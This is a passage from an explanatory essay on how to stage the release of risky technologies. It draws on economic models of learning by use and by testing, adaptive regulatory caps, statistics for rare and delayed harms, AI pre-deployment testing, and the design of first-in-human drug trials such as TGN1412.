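μ = (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

which is about 39%. (The January 2024 draft by Gans misprints this formula and the next one. The versions given here follow from the model's assumptions.)

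If nobody can stop using the technology, the people admitted in the first period go on suffering the harm after it shows. This subtracts δμx²(d − b), and the best first release becomes

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

or about 69% of people.

| First-period release | Expected net benefit if reversible | Expected net benefit if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 69% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
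| Everybody | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Releasing an irreversible technology to everybody is sure to reveal the harm, but by then there is nobody left to protect.

The prospect of learning from use should make a planner more cautious if they expect a net benefit from the technology, and less cautious if they expect a net loss. If the chance of harm is 20%, a planner who can learn should release the irreversible technology to 69% of people, while one who can't would release it to everybody. If the chance is 27%, use brings a small loss on average, so a planner who can't learn would release it to nobody, but one who can should still release it to about 45% of people.

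### When tests can replace use

Now let tests catch a real harm with probability λ during the first period, without any release. Gans calls this "lab learning" and treats it as an alternative to learning by use. If the technology is irreversible and only tests teach anything, admitting one more person early gains b − μd at once. But the planner can no longer protect that person if the tests find a harm, which costs δμλ(d − b) on average. The planner should therefore wait if

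λ > (b − μd)/(δμ(d − b))

In the example, that means waiting if tests would catch more than about 37% of harms.

The threshold is higher if use also provides evidence. The table assumes that tests and use each have an independent chance of revealing the harm.

| Share of harms that tests would catch | Best first release if only tests teach | Best first release if use teaches too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 69% |
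| 20% | 100% | 61% |
| 40% | 0% | 48% |
| 60% | 0% | 21% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

When society can learn both by waiting and by using the technology, waiting completely is best only if tests would catch more than about 69% of harms. Even when tests catch well below that share, improving them makes the best first release smaller.

These thresholds also depend on giving the two periods almost equal weight, but six months of testing may come before decades of use. If the later period counts for ten times as much as the first, and society learns only from tests, waiting is worthwhile even if the tests would catch just 4% of harms. If society also learns from use, the threshold for complete waiting falls from 69% to about 52%. A short delay for testing is therefore easier to justify than it was under nearly equal weights, provided that the step is irreversible. If the planner can withdraw the technology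 and the average user benefits, there is no reason to wait for the tests, because the planner can release it now and withdraw it if the tests reveal a harm.

### How much use it takes to learn

The 69% follows from the assumption that the chance of finding a harm rises in direct proportion to use, so it is not a sensible first stage for a real product. Under that assumption, releasing a service with 100 million potential users to a million people would reveal only 1% of harms. Many harms would show up much sooner than the assumption implies.

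Suppose instead that releasing the technology to 5% of people reveals nine in ten harms. For the irreversible technology, a 5% release then yields 0.65 on average. Any release to more than about a fifth of people yields less, even if it is sure to reveal the harm. A small first stage is best when it provides most of the evidence, because most people can then still avoid the harm.

Gans's advice to general readers is closer to this than to the 69%. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans's article in Project Syndicate, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

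If a technology is reversible and its average user benefits, full release is best however quickly evidence accumulates. This result holds because the model assumes that harm is proportional to use. If harm grows faster than use, as in Brainard's case, even a temporary full release can do more harm than the evidence is worth.

### Taking a larger step to learn more

A planner may choose a larger step than immediate results would justify because it will give a clearer signal. Economists call this *deliberate experimentation*.

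Suppose a policy-maker faces a gap of 100 now and will face another gap of 100 in the next period. Each unit of action closes either 0.5 or 1.5 units of the gap, with equal odds, and the effect is the same in both periods. Brainard's rule gives a step of 80, with an expected loss of 2,000. A policy-maker who knew the effect could close the gap exactly and lose nothing. Let the chance of learning the effect from a first step of r be r%, up to 100%. The expected loss over both periods is

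(100 − r)² + 0.25r² + 2,000(1 − r/100)

The best first step is 88. Compared with a step of 80, it raises the expected immediate loss by 80 but lowers the expected later loss by 160.

Wieland (2003), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, found the same pattern for a central bank that is unsure how unemployment affects inflation. The best policy was more aggressive than Brainard's rule but usually less aggressive than a policy that ignored the uncertainty. It was more aggressive than both only when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to its target.

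That exception arises because deliberate experimentation matters most when ordinary policy would produce no evidence. If the first gap in the example is zero, a policy-maker following Brainard's rule does nothing and so learns nothing. The best first step is then 8, although someone who knew the effect would not act at all.

When the first gap is 100, by contrast, the extra 8 units lower the total expected loss by only about 3%, because a step of 80 would reveal the effect four times out of five anyway. *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cacciatore, Matveev and Sekkel, 2022), a review for the Bank of Canada, reaches a similar conclusion about central banks: learning from experience improves policy, but the gains from experimenting on purpose are typically small. Those gains may be larger after a major structural change or an unprecedented shock, when there is little reliable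 data.

A technology that nobody has used yet is closer to this last situation. The first stage can therefore be worth running even at an expected loss, while later stages may produce enough evidence without being deliberately enlarged.

Too little experimentation can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Wieland's earlier work on German reunification showed how a central bank's wrong beliefs could reinforce themselves and keep money growth and inflation off target. The same can happen with a technology if people learn only by using it. A planner who wrongly thinks it too dangerous to try will never see the evidence that would correct the error. If the planner instead wrongly thinks it safe, the mistake will eventually become clear, but only after users have been harmed.

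### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Gans's planner sees all the evidence and sets the pace. In practice, a company usually decides how fast to expand, often learns about harms first, and may have reasons to keep quiet about them. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a firm that learns privately as it develops an irreversible technology. The regulator knows neither what the firm has learned nor what it might learn, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. Under one such rule, the firm pays a fixed entry fee and can then expand without further charge up to a hard cap, but not beyond it.

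A numerical example shows why a cap can be safer than a tax. Suppose a product with l million users gives society l units of benefit if it is safe and causes 0.2l² units of harm if it is not, and the chance of harm is 20%. The firm receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Society would do best with 10 million users, while the firm wants 100 million. If the firm learns nothing, the regulator can bring it to 10 million with either a cap or a tax of 0.72 units per million users.

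In this case, the firm runs private tests. If they reveal the harm, it abandons the product. Otherwise, it becomes more confident and expands as far as the rule allows or as far as remains profitable after the tax. The table treats the tax as a transfer within society, so the revenue counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

| Firm's estimate of the chance of harm after clean tests | Users under the tax, in millions | Society's expected result under the tax | Society's expected result under the cap |
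|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the tests teach nothing) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 45 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 115 | −19 | 7.2 |

Better private information improves the result under the cap but worsens it under the tax. After clean tests, the firm is confident enough to pay the tax and keep growing, although a regulator with the same evidence would want it to stop much earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism*. They show that with no regulation, or with a tax at a constant rate, it can make society's worst-case loss grow without limit as the possible scale of the technology grows. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale prevents this, as does a hard cap, which is the extreme form of such a tax.

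Below the cap, firms pay no charge for each further step. If a firm that bears only part of the harm still decides to stop, the news must be bad enough that society would want to stop too. A charge on each step could make the firm give up on a technology worth developing.

When clean tests lower the chance of harm to 5%, society would do best with about 47 million users, which gives an expected result of 19, compared with 7.2 under the cap. But the regulator cannot safely raise the cap just because the firm asks, since a weakly optimistic firm would make the same request as one with excellent evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore recommend that the regulator change the cap only in response to what it learns itself, which makes its expertise valuable.

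*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that a tax cannot achieve the best result because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. The paper proposes that the regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a regulatory sandbox. After a trial, the regulator would decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

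### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, adds learning by waiting, so what people know depends on both the level the technology has reached and the time that has passed. The two kinds of evidence need not be independent. A few odd complaints from an early stage may look like chance until a later stage produces hundreds of the same kind.

To set the limit, the regulator solves the simpler problem of how far it would expand the technology in each period if it were in charge, had only its own information and could never scale it back. It must allow for what it may learn later from further expansion and from the passage of time. The resulting path is a ceiling for the firm, which may expand more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this ceiling an *adaptive speed limit* because the path depends on evidence.

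The best irreversible plan in Gans's example has the same form. It would cap use at 69% of people in the first period. In the second period, the cap would rise to 100% if no harm had appeared and stay at 69% otherwise.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under such limits, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever else the firm learns, and that no other rule can guarantee more. A firm that expands more slowly than the limit allows gives up some gains if the technology is good, but it can still stay small if bad news arrives. The proof shows that when this trade-off is worthwhile for a risk-seeking firm, it is also worthwhile for society.

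The second theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. A rule that had the same caps but also paid the firm a bonus for reaching them would offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to cancel the bonus, because without it a firm with bad news would be more willing to stop. Keeping the same rule matters because a firm that expects a change may expand or hold back to influence the next rule.

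Both results hold only if the firm is more willing than society to take risks. A speed limit cannot help if the firm is too cautious, perhaps because it receives little of the benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. A regulator that starts with a badly mistaken estimate of the danger will choose the wrong limit.

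### Waiting to repair a harm

A technology can become safer over time as well as better understood. Developers may find a technical fix, and governments may pass laws or build institutions that limit the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a harmful technology become safe at a rate that falls or stays the same as its scale grows. The regulator then has to account for this possibility when it calculates the speed limit, but both theorems still hold.

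Repairs can justify waiting even if nobody learns anything. In Gans's irreversible example, without tests or any evidence from use, releasing the technology to everyone immediately yields 0.38. Waiting one period would be better if it gave developers more than about a 28% chance of removing a real harm that they could not remove after a full release. If they could fix the harm just as easily after release, waiting would only delay the benefits.

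Gans points out that when learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, measures that limit the damage, such as repair, make learning less valuable because there is less harm left to avoid. If such measures cut the damage in the example from 4 to 2, the value of the evidence from a full release falls from 0.54 to 0.18. But the immediate net benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is enough to make full release the best choice even if it is irreversible.

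### Which harms fit which model

The models reach different recommendations partly because they describe different decisions.

| Model | How people learn | Who sets the pace | Can users go back? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | From time alone, and everyone learns the same | A planner | Some cannot | Adopt slowly at first, then faster |
| Gans | From use, or from tests | A planner who sees all the evidence | Both cases | Release fully if reversible, and partly or later if not |
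| Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* | From scale, with private evidence for the firm | A firm, under a regulator's rule | No | A hard cap |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Technology Speed Limits* | From scale and time, with extra evidence for the firm | A firm, under a regulator's rule | No | A cap that moves with public evidence |

Tests work best when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Gans gives drugs, medical treatments and building codes as areas where people already rely on checks before release. A poisonous compound is also poisonous in the laboratory, so testing it is worth the time. The same is at least partly true of dangerous abilities in an AI model, such as finding flaws in software, because testers can look for them before the public has access.

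Harms that depend on how people respond are harder to find in advance. Gans suggests that generative AI could make students' work harder to assess and so reduce their motivation, but could also give them new ways to learn. A short trial might show the first effect and miss the second. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a trial and change behaviour only after many people use it. Society would learn little from pausing such products unless researchers used the time to run realistic trials.

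Many of these behavioural harms are also hard to reverse. Gans's analysis would favour wide use if schools could easily stop using AI. If they cannot, as Acemoglu and Lensman fear, it favours a partial release, starting with a few schools if those would reveal most of the harm. Publishing a model's weights is nearly all-or-nothing, so the evidence has to come from tests and hosted access beforehand.

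*Technology Speed Limits* applies best to slow harms that appear only in wide use, such as a gradual loss of skills among workers. Neither a long wait at a tiny scale nor a quick expansion would reveal these harms in time. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the 2023 call for a pause in AI development now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. This experience is good evidence about harms that appear quickly, but much weaker evidence about slow ones.

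Some harms may not fit any of these models. Gans doubts that regulators can learn from either tests or use how to deal with a technology that concentrates economic and political power, and thinks that problem calls for broader institutional change. Gans adds that one country can learn from adoption in another. This gives each country a reason to let others go first, so together they may learn too little from use even when all would benefit from the evidence.

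## What can a small first stage fail to reveal?

Gans's argument for learning by use depends on early use exposing the harm. If the first stage reveals no harm, the technology may be safe, but the harm may also be rare, arise only when many people use the technology, or begin at a level nobody has yet reached.

### Harms too rare to show

Suppose 1,000 people have used a product and none has suffered a particular harm. If the harm affects a share r of users, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound of about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 users.

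If none of the first 1,000 users shows harm, the planner can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 0.3%. That still allows for nearly 300,000 cases among 100 million users. Even a harm that affects one user in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first thousand.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations without serious complications. None of the published series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

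Under the same bound, a planner who will accept at most K cases among the next group of users should limit that group to Kn/3 users. The table starts from 1,000 users with no observed cases. It assumes that every later stage also has none and that any harm would appear before the next stage begins.

| Cases the planner would accept in one stage | Largest next stage | Further stages needed to reach 100 million users |
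|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 33 | about 350 |

For a mild rash, a planner might accept 300 cases and expand a hundredfold at a time. The last row describes a harm so serious that the planner wants no more than about a one-in-ten chance of even a single case, and there a clean record alone can hardly justify any useful expansion. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would need 275 million test miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill about one person per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

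Using the 3/n upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that conservative bounds may backfire in later calculations and recommends using the whole range of plausible rates. Suppose an established product harms 0.2% of its users. A planner who assumes the new product harms 0.3% will keep the old one. But if all rates seemed equally likely before the trial, there is now about an 87% chance that the new product is safer.

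### Evidence beyond a clean record

Aircraft makers could never certify a plane from test flights alone. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the number of flights before certification at perhaps 1,000, while all the planes of one type may make 100 million or more. They suggest that certifiers combine the flights with confidence gained from inspecting the software. The chance that n flights pass without a software failure is

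p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

where p is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and q is the chance of failure per flight if it has one. However large n becomes, the result never falls below p.

A planner who starts out 90% sure that there is no fault can use this formula to size the next stage. After a clean record, and with the least favourable value of q, the chance that the next stage is also free of failures is 97% if it is as large as all the experience so far, 93% if it is ten times as large, and 90% if it is a thousand times as large. Rushby and colleagues describe a fleet of planes growing in this way, where the first approval needs to cover only the few planes that will fly in the next six months, and their record then supports a larger fleet for the following six.

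*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a similar approach for self-driving cars. The approach works only if the initial confidence is justified and the product stays the same. A software update can introduce a fault that the old version's record gives no evidence of.

Tests of AI systems usually turn up some failures, which the developer then fixes, but a kind of failure that nobody has seen may remain. A classic estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind, originally meant for undiscovered animal species, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions produce 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the next session has about a 1.2% chance of producing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*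 (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a stopping rule. It gives an upper bound on that chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. The method requires test tasks that resemble those in real use or differ from them in a known way.

Near misses can reveal more than a simple count of failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test question was to draw a harmful answer, even if the model had not given one. They took the ten most dangerous questions, fitted a line to how the danger rose with the number of questions, and extended it to much larger numbers. In one set of misuse tests, they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts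 are rough, but if all 900 answers had been harmless, a count of failures would have given no warning. The method does not cover users who ask different kinds of questions after release, or attackers who adapt.

Attackers may also build on partial successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. An AI agent has tried each step ten times from prepared starting points and always failed. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record is enough to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

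### Harms that need a crowd

All these methods assume that later users resemble earlier ones. Early users are often volunteers, employees or invited experts, and they know the developer is watching. They may be more skilled than the general public and less likely to attempt fraud.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting raises confidence in its safety in another. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, a cautious estimate of confidence in the car's safety there was 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised it to only 90%, and more of them would have added little. The new setting in this example was easier than the old one, with fewer adverse scenarios.

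A random sample of users would solve the problem of selection, but some harms do not exist until many people use the technology. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effect on profit margins. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competing stations when both adopted the software, while prices did not change at stations without a local rival. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reports that margins did not change when only one of the two competitors adopted it. The software had apparently learned to avoid price wars without any agreement between the owners.

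Suppose a country has 10,000 towns with two stations each, and a trial gives the software to 1% of stations at random. On average, only one town will have it at both stations. If every station then adopts it, the number of adopters rises a hundredfold, but the number of towns with it at both stations rises ten-thousandfold. The harm grows with the square of use, as in Brainard's model, so a small trial would show almost none of it.

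A better trial would give the software to every station in a few towns. It would also have to run for a long time, because prices began to rise only some time after adoption. *Algorithmic collusion* rates the evidence from Germany as weak support, since the effect was statistically significant only with a method that tries to separate the software's effect from stations' reasons for adopting it.

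The same design could help measure effects on schools. If one student in a class uses AI to write essays, the teacher may not change anything. If all of them do, the school may have to stop setting essays. A trial can reveal this if it covers whole schools, but not if it includes only one student from each. Effects on a national labour market or on public trust in news are harder to test, because there may be no smaller unit in which the whole effect occurs.

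### A threshold that could be anywhere

Some harms begin suddenly. For instance, a hospital system may cope with rising demand until it runs out of beds. Suppose a planner can raise the level of release from 0 to 100, and the threshold at which disaster begins is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The planner intends to go to 60, but will stop as soon as there are signs that the release has crossed the threshold.

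| Way of going from 0 to 60 | Chance of crossing the threshold | Average overshoot when the planner notices |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 60 | 60% | 30 |
| Steps of 10, crossing noticed before the next step | 60% | 5 |
| Steps of 10, crossing noticed two steps later | 60% | 20 |
| Steps of 5 taken twice as often, noticed four steps later | 60% | 18 |
| Steps of 5 taken no more often, noticed two steps later | 60% | 11 |

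The chance of crossing the threshold depends only on how far the planner expands the release. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, which matters if a small overshoot does less damage or is easier to reverse. But when the planner notices a crossing late, halving the steps and taking them twice as often hardly helps, because the overshoot then depends mainly on how far the release advances during the delay.

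Under the 3/n rule for rare harms, each stage with no observed harm justifies a larger one. With this threshold, however, a step of the same size is more likely to cross it each time, even if the planner knows that all the earlier steps were safe, because the threshold must lie somewhere in the remaining range. The chance of crossing is 10% for the step from 0 to 10, 20% for the step from 50 to 60, and 50% for the step from 80 to 90.

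### When the danger may already be on its way

A planner may be unable to tell that the release has crossed the threshold until disaster strikes. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies this problem. In its model, reaching an untried level may trigger a catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who cannot hear the first crack and so does not know to turn back.

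They call the chance that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the *legacy of the past*. This chance depends on how high the level has been and when it got there. The table assumes that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that the delay averages ten years, and that no catastrophe has happened so far.

| How the planner reached level 40 | Legacy of the past |
|---|---|
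| In one jump, just now | 40% |
| In a steady rise over the last 20 years | 22% |
| In one jump, 20 years ago | 8% |

Three planners at the same level, with equally clean records, therefore face very different dangers. If they stay at 40, the legacy will fade towards zero, but any step to a new level will raise it again.

The best policy depends on two targets. One is the level at which the planner would stop if no catastrophe were on its way. The other is the level the planner would choose if a catastrophe were certain to come. When the planner raises the level and then stops for good, the stopping point satisfies

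G = k × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

G is the gain from raising the level by one more unit, and π is the legacy. If no catastrophe is under way, the extra unit has a chance h of triggering one that does damage D. If one is already under way, the extra unit adds D′ to the damage. The factor k discounts the damage because it arrives later.

When holding back would do little to limit the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner go further, an effect Liski and Salanié call *fatalism*. Suppose each unit is worth 1, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 50 whatever the level. If the damage were immediate, the planner would stop at 50. With an average delay of ten years and a discount rate of 4%, the future loss counts as only 36, so a planner with no legacy stops at 64. A planner whose legacy is 50% at the stopping point goes on to 82, because it has less left to lose.

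The argument is valid within the model but open to abuse. A developer that has expanded recklessly has a high legacy and can cite it as a reason to expand further. The model also has only one threshold. If there were higher thresholds that could each cause a separate disaster, the planner would still have a lot to lose.

When damage depends strongly on the level when the catastrophe strikes, a high legacy has the opposite effect. The planner should first cut the level, wait for the legacy to fade, and then raise the level again. In one of Liski and Salanié's pandemic simulations, where the catastrophe is a collapse of the health system, the planner inherits 230 infections on the model's scale. The best policy is a complete lockdown, followed by a gradual relaxation until infections return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level.

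A technology release could follow the same path. Suppose many banks have quickly come to rely on one AI system, and a hidden flaw might make it fail. The damage depends on how many banks are using the system when it fails. A regulator who fears the flaw is already leading to a failure should reduce that number for a while, even without any sign of trouble, and can later restore it. This would not work for model weights that people have already copied.

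Liski and Salanié suggest that the legacy might explain why Sweden restricted social life less than Finland and Norway early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained, which resembles a belief that the catastrophe was already coming. But they did not measure what the governments believed, and other differences between the countries could also explain their choices.

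### Climate models that learn at once

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) studies a planner who does not know where a climate threshold lies. In the model, crossing the threshold permanently changes how the climate behaves. The planner observes the climate's response in each period and, if nothing has changed, learns that every temperature reached so far is safe. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, increasingly over time, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

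A lower peak is the right kind of response to a hidden threshold, because only the final level affects the chance of crossing it. But a planner who learns immediately whether a step has crossed the threshold never has to worry about earlier steps. In the example, such a planner would regard level 40 as safe on the day it was reached, while Liski and Salanié's planner would see a 40% chance that a catastrophe was coming. Fast learning also removes the reason to retreat and return. Liski and Salanié's assumption of delayed learning is more realistic for an ice sheet that might take decades to show that it has begun an irreversible collapse.

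Retreat and return may even happen repeatedly. Tankov (2025) models a planner who receives noisy signals about whether the climate has passed a tipping point and finds that the best policy alternates between strong and weak emission cuts as the perceived danger changes.

### Why not take a larger step?

For many harms, holding a small stage for longer reveals as much as making it larger. If a harm can occur with any use, 1,000 people using a service for ten months provide as much evidence as 10,000 people using it for one month. If the harm takes three months to appear, the smaller group adds 3,000 user-months of exposure during that delay, compared with 30,000 for the larger group.

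Running a small first stage for longer won't reveal a harm that affects only certain people if none of them are in the group. Suppose a drug is dangerous only to people with a condition that affects one in 5,000. A group of 1,000 has an 82% chance of including nobody with it, however long the trial lasts. The planner needs more people, but should still limit how many join at once to keep the possible number of cases acceptable. For harms that arise only when many people in a community use the technology, the planner should first change who is included, for example by enrolling everybody in a few towns, before adding more users everywhere.

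For a hidden threshold, a larger step only increases the overshoot. The planner can instead wait for the legacy to fall before each new step. With steps of 10, an average delay of ten years and a rule that the legacy must fall below 5%, the planner would wait about 7.5 years after the first step, 12.5 after the second and 13.5 after the third. The waits get longer because each step shrinks the remaining range in which the threshold could lie.

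Waiting reduces the danger left by earlier steps, but it does not make the next level safer. The planner therefore also needs a rule for when to stop expanding, even if nothing has gone wrong. In the example with immediate damage of 50, the stopping point is halfway up the range. A planner who continued until the first sign of trouble would be certain to cross the threshold.

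## How do medicine and software set step size and waiting time?

Drug and software companies release products so often that both industries have written rules for how far to expand at each step and how long to wait between steps. Many of the current rules for first human drug trials followed a London trial in which the waits were far too short.

### Six volunteers in one hour

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Two received a placebo and six received 0.1 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight. That dose seemed small because it was one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no visible harm in monkeys. Later groups were to receive 0.5, 1 and 2 mg per kilogram.

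*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were ten minutes apart. Five of the six men who received the drug developed severe headaches, after a median of 60 minutes. All six were critically ill within 16 hours, but all survived.

The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., about when the first man's symptoms would have begun. All six had back pain within 95 minutes of receiving it, so a two-hour interval would have given a warning whichever of them went first. If the staff had then stopped, one man would have fallen ill instead of six. Treating all eight volunteers at two-hour intervals would have taken 14 hours instead of 70 minutes.

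The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the interval, although the drug's maker had told the committee that a dangerous immune reaction was possible but unlikely.

A small first dose is safe only if researchers know roughly how strong the drug is. In this trial, the researchers had badly misjudged its strength from animal tests, so even a dose 500 times smaller than the one that was safe in animals was too large. Waiting longer after the first man's dose would have protected the other five, even if no one knew the drug's strength.

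The Royal Statistical Society recommended a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge. Suppose a trial gives six people the drug and six a placebo. Treating them one at a time takes eleven intervals. Treating them in pairs, with one person on the drug and one on the placebo, takes five. Both designs expose one person at a time to the drug, so pairing saves time without adding risk.

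### What the European rules require

The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first human trials in 2007. The agency decided to revise it after a trial in Rennes in January 2016 killed one volunteer and put five others in hospital, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) recommends that one person normally receive each new dose before the rest of the group. The wait between that person and the others depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain its effects are. Researchers can start the next group only after they have treated the previous group and reviewed its safety data. They must also consider late reactions in earlier groups, such as one that appears on day 7 when the decision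 to raise the dose required only 48 hours of data.

The guideline sets no standard dose increase. Researchers should take smaller steps when harm may rise steeply with the dose, or when they are unsure how steeply it rises, which is consistent with Brainard's result. They should also consider how reliably they could detect a reaction before it became serious or irreversible.

In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction, or after two people in the same group have severe reactions. Researchers may lengthen a review if new data raise questions and the trial's plan allows it, but they can shorten one only by formally changing the approved plan.

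### Side effects that come after the next dose

Many cancer drug trials are designed to find the highest dose that causes severe side effects in no more than an acceptable share of patients, usually 20 to 30%. Doctors treat a small group, watch it for a fixed period, usually one treatment cycle (often 28 days), and then choose the next group's dose.

Many side effects take longer to appear. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 36 trials in which 57% of severe side effects came after the first treatment cycle. For nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* gives median onset times of 5 weeks for skin problems and 15 weeks for kidney problems.

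Suppose a trial has ten groups of three patients, and side effects can take up to 18 weeks to appear. If doctors wait 18 weeks after treating each group, the trial lasts 180 weeks. If they start a new group every six weeks, the trial lasts 72 weeks, but they have to choose most doses before the previous two groups have finished follow-up.

*Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) proposed giving partial weight to patients whose follow-up is incomplete. Let p be the chance of a severe side effect over the whole follow-up period. The model assumes that a patient who has completed a fraction w of that period has had a chance wp of showing one so far. A patient who has already had a severe side effect counts in full.

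For example, nine patients have received the same dose. Three have completed all 18 weeks, three have completed 12 and three have completed 6. One of the patients in the earliest group had a severe side effect. The probability of this result is proportional to

p(1 − p)² × (1 − 2p/3)³ × (1 − p/3)³

which is highest when p is about 17%. Leaving out the six unfinished patients would give an estimate of 33%, while counting them as safe would give 11%. If the target is 20%, those two estimates suggest lowering and raising the dose respectively, while the weighted estimate suggests staying close to it. The full method fits a curve to the results at every dose and gives the next group the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

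These weights assume that side effects are equally likely at any time during follow-up. If they appear only in the last six weeks, the six unfinished patients provide no evidence, and 33% is the better estimate. The method can then raise doses too quickly, especially if patients join fast. Statisticians have proposed rules that pause enrolment when the risk at the next dose looks too high.

The same assumption matters even more for the online service that grows tenfold a month. If its harm is equally likely to appear at any time in a user's first three months, the 100,000 people using it after three months provide as much evidence as 37,000 people followed for the full three months would. If the harm always takes three months to appear, they provide only as much as 1,000 such people would.

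### Trial length and overdoses in simulations

Barnett and colleagues compared eight designs that allow for late side effects, simulating 5,000 trials of each design in every scenario. Each trial enrolled up to 30 patients and followed each one for 18 weeks. The table compares four designs in two scenarios with few stopping rules.

| Design | Lowest dose is right: trials that choose it | Lowest dose is right: average number of patients overdosed | Fourth dose is right: trials that choose it | Fourth dose is right: average length |
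|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and Chappell's method, slightly adapted | 80% | 6 of 14 | under 30% | 55 weeks |
| The same method using actual drug quantities | 87% | 3 of 12 | under 30% | 53 weeks |
| A score for the type and severity of side effects | 82% | 2 of 10 | under 30% | 44 weeks |
| A model of severity in each cycle | 41% | 14 of 20 | 62% | 55 weeks |

One design overdosed the most patients when the drug was very toxic but was the best at finding the right dose when the drug was milder. Barnett and colleagues suspect that its starting assumptions happened to match the milder scenario. The other designs in the table were safer with the very toxic drug but usually failed to find the right dose of the milder one.

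Longer trials were not always more accurate. In the milder scenario, two of the other designs took an average of 81 and 95 weeks, and both chose the right dose less than 30% of the time.

When every dose was unsafe, even realistic stopping rules often failed to stop the trial. The two best designs stopped for safety in about 72% of trials. Another design stopped in only 29% of trials and recommended the lowest dose in half of trials.

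### A harm that doctors found after approval

Staged trials are much worse at finding harms that look like ordinary illness. US regulators approved rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. In a trial published in November 2000, patients taking it had more heart attacks than patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts.

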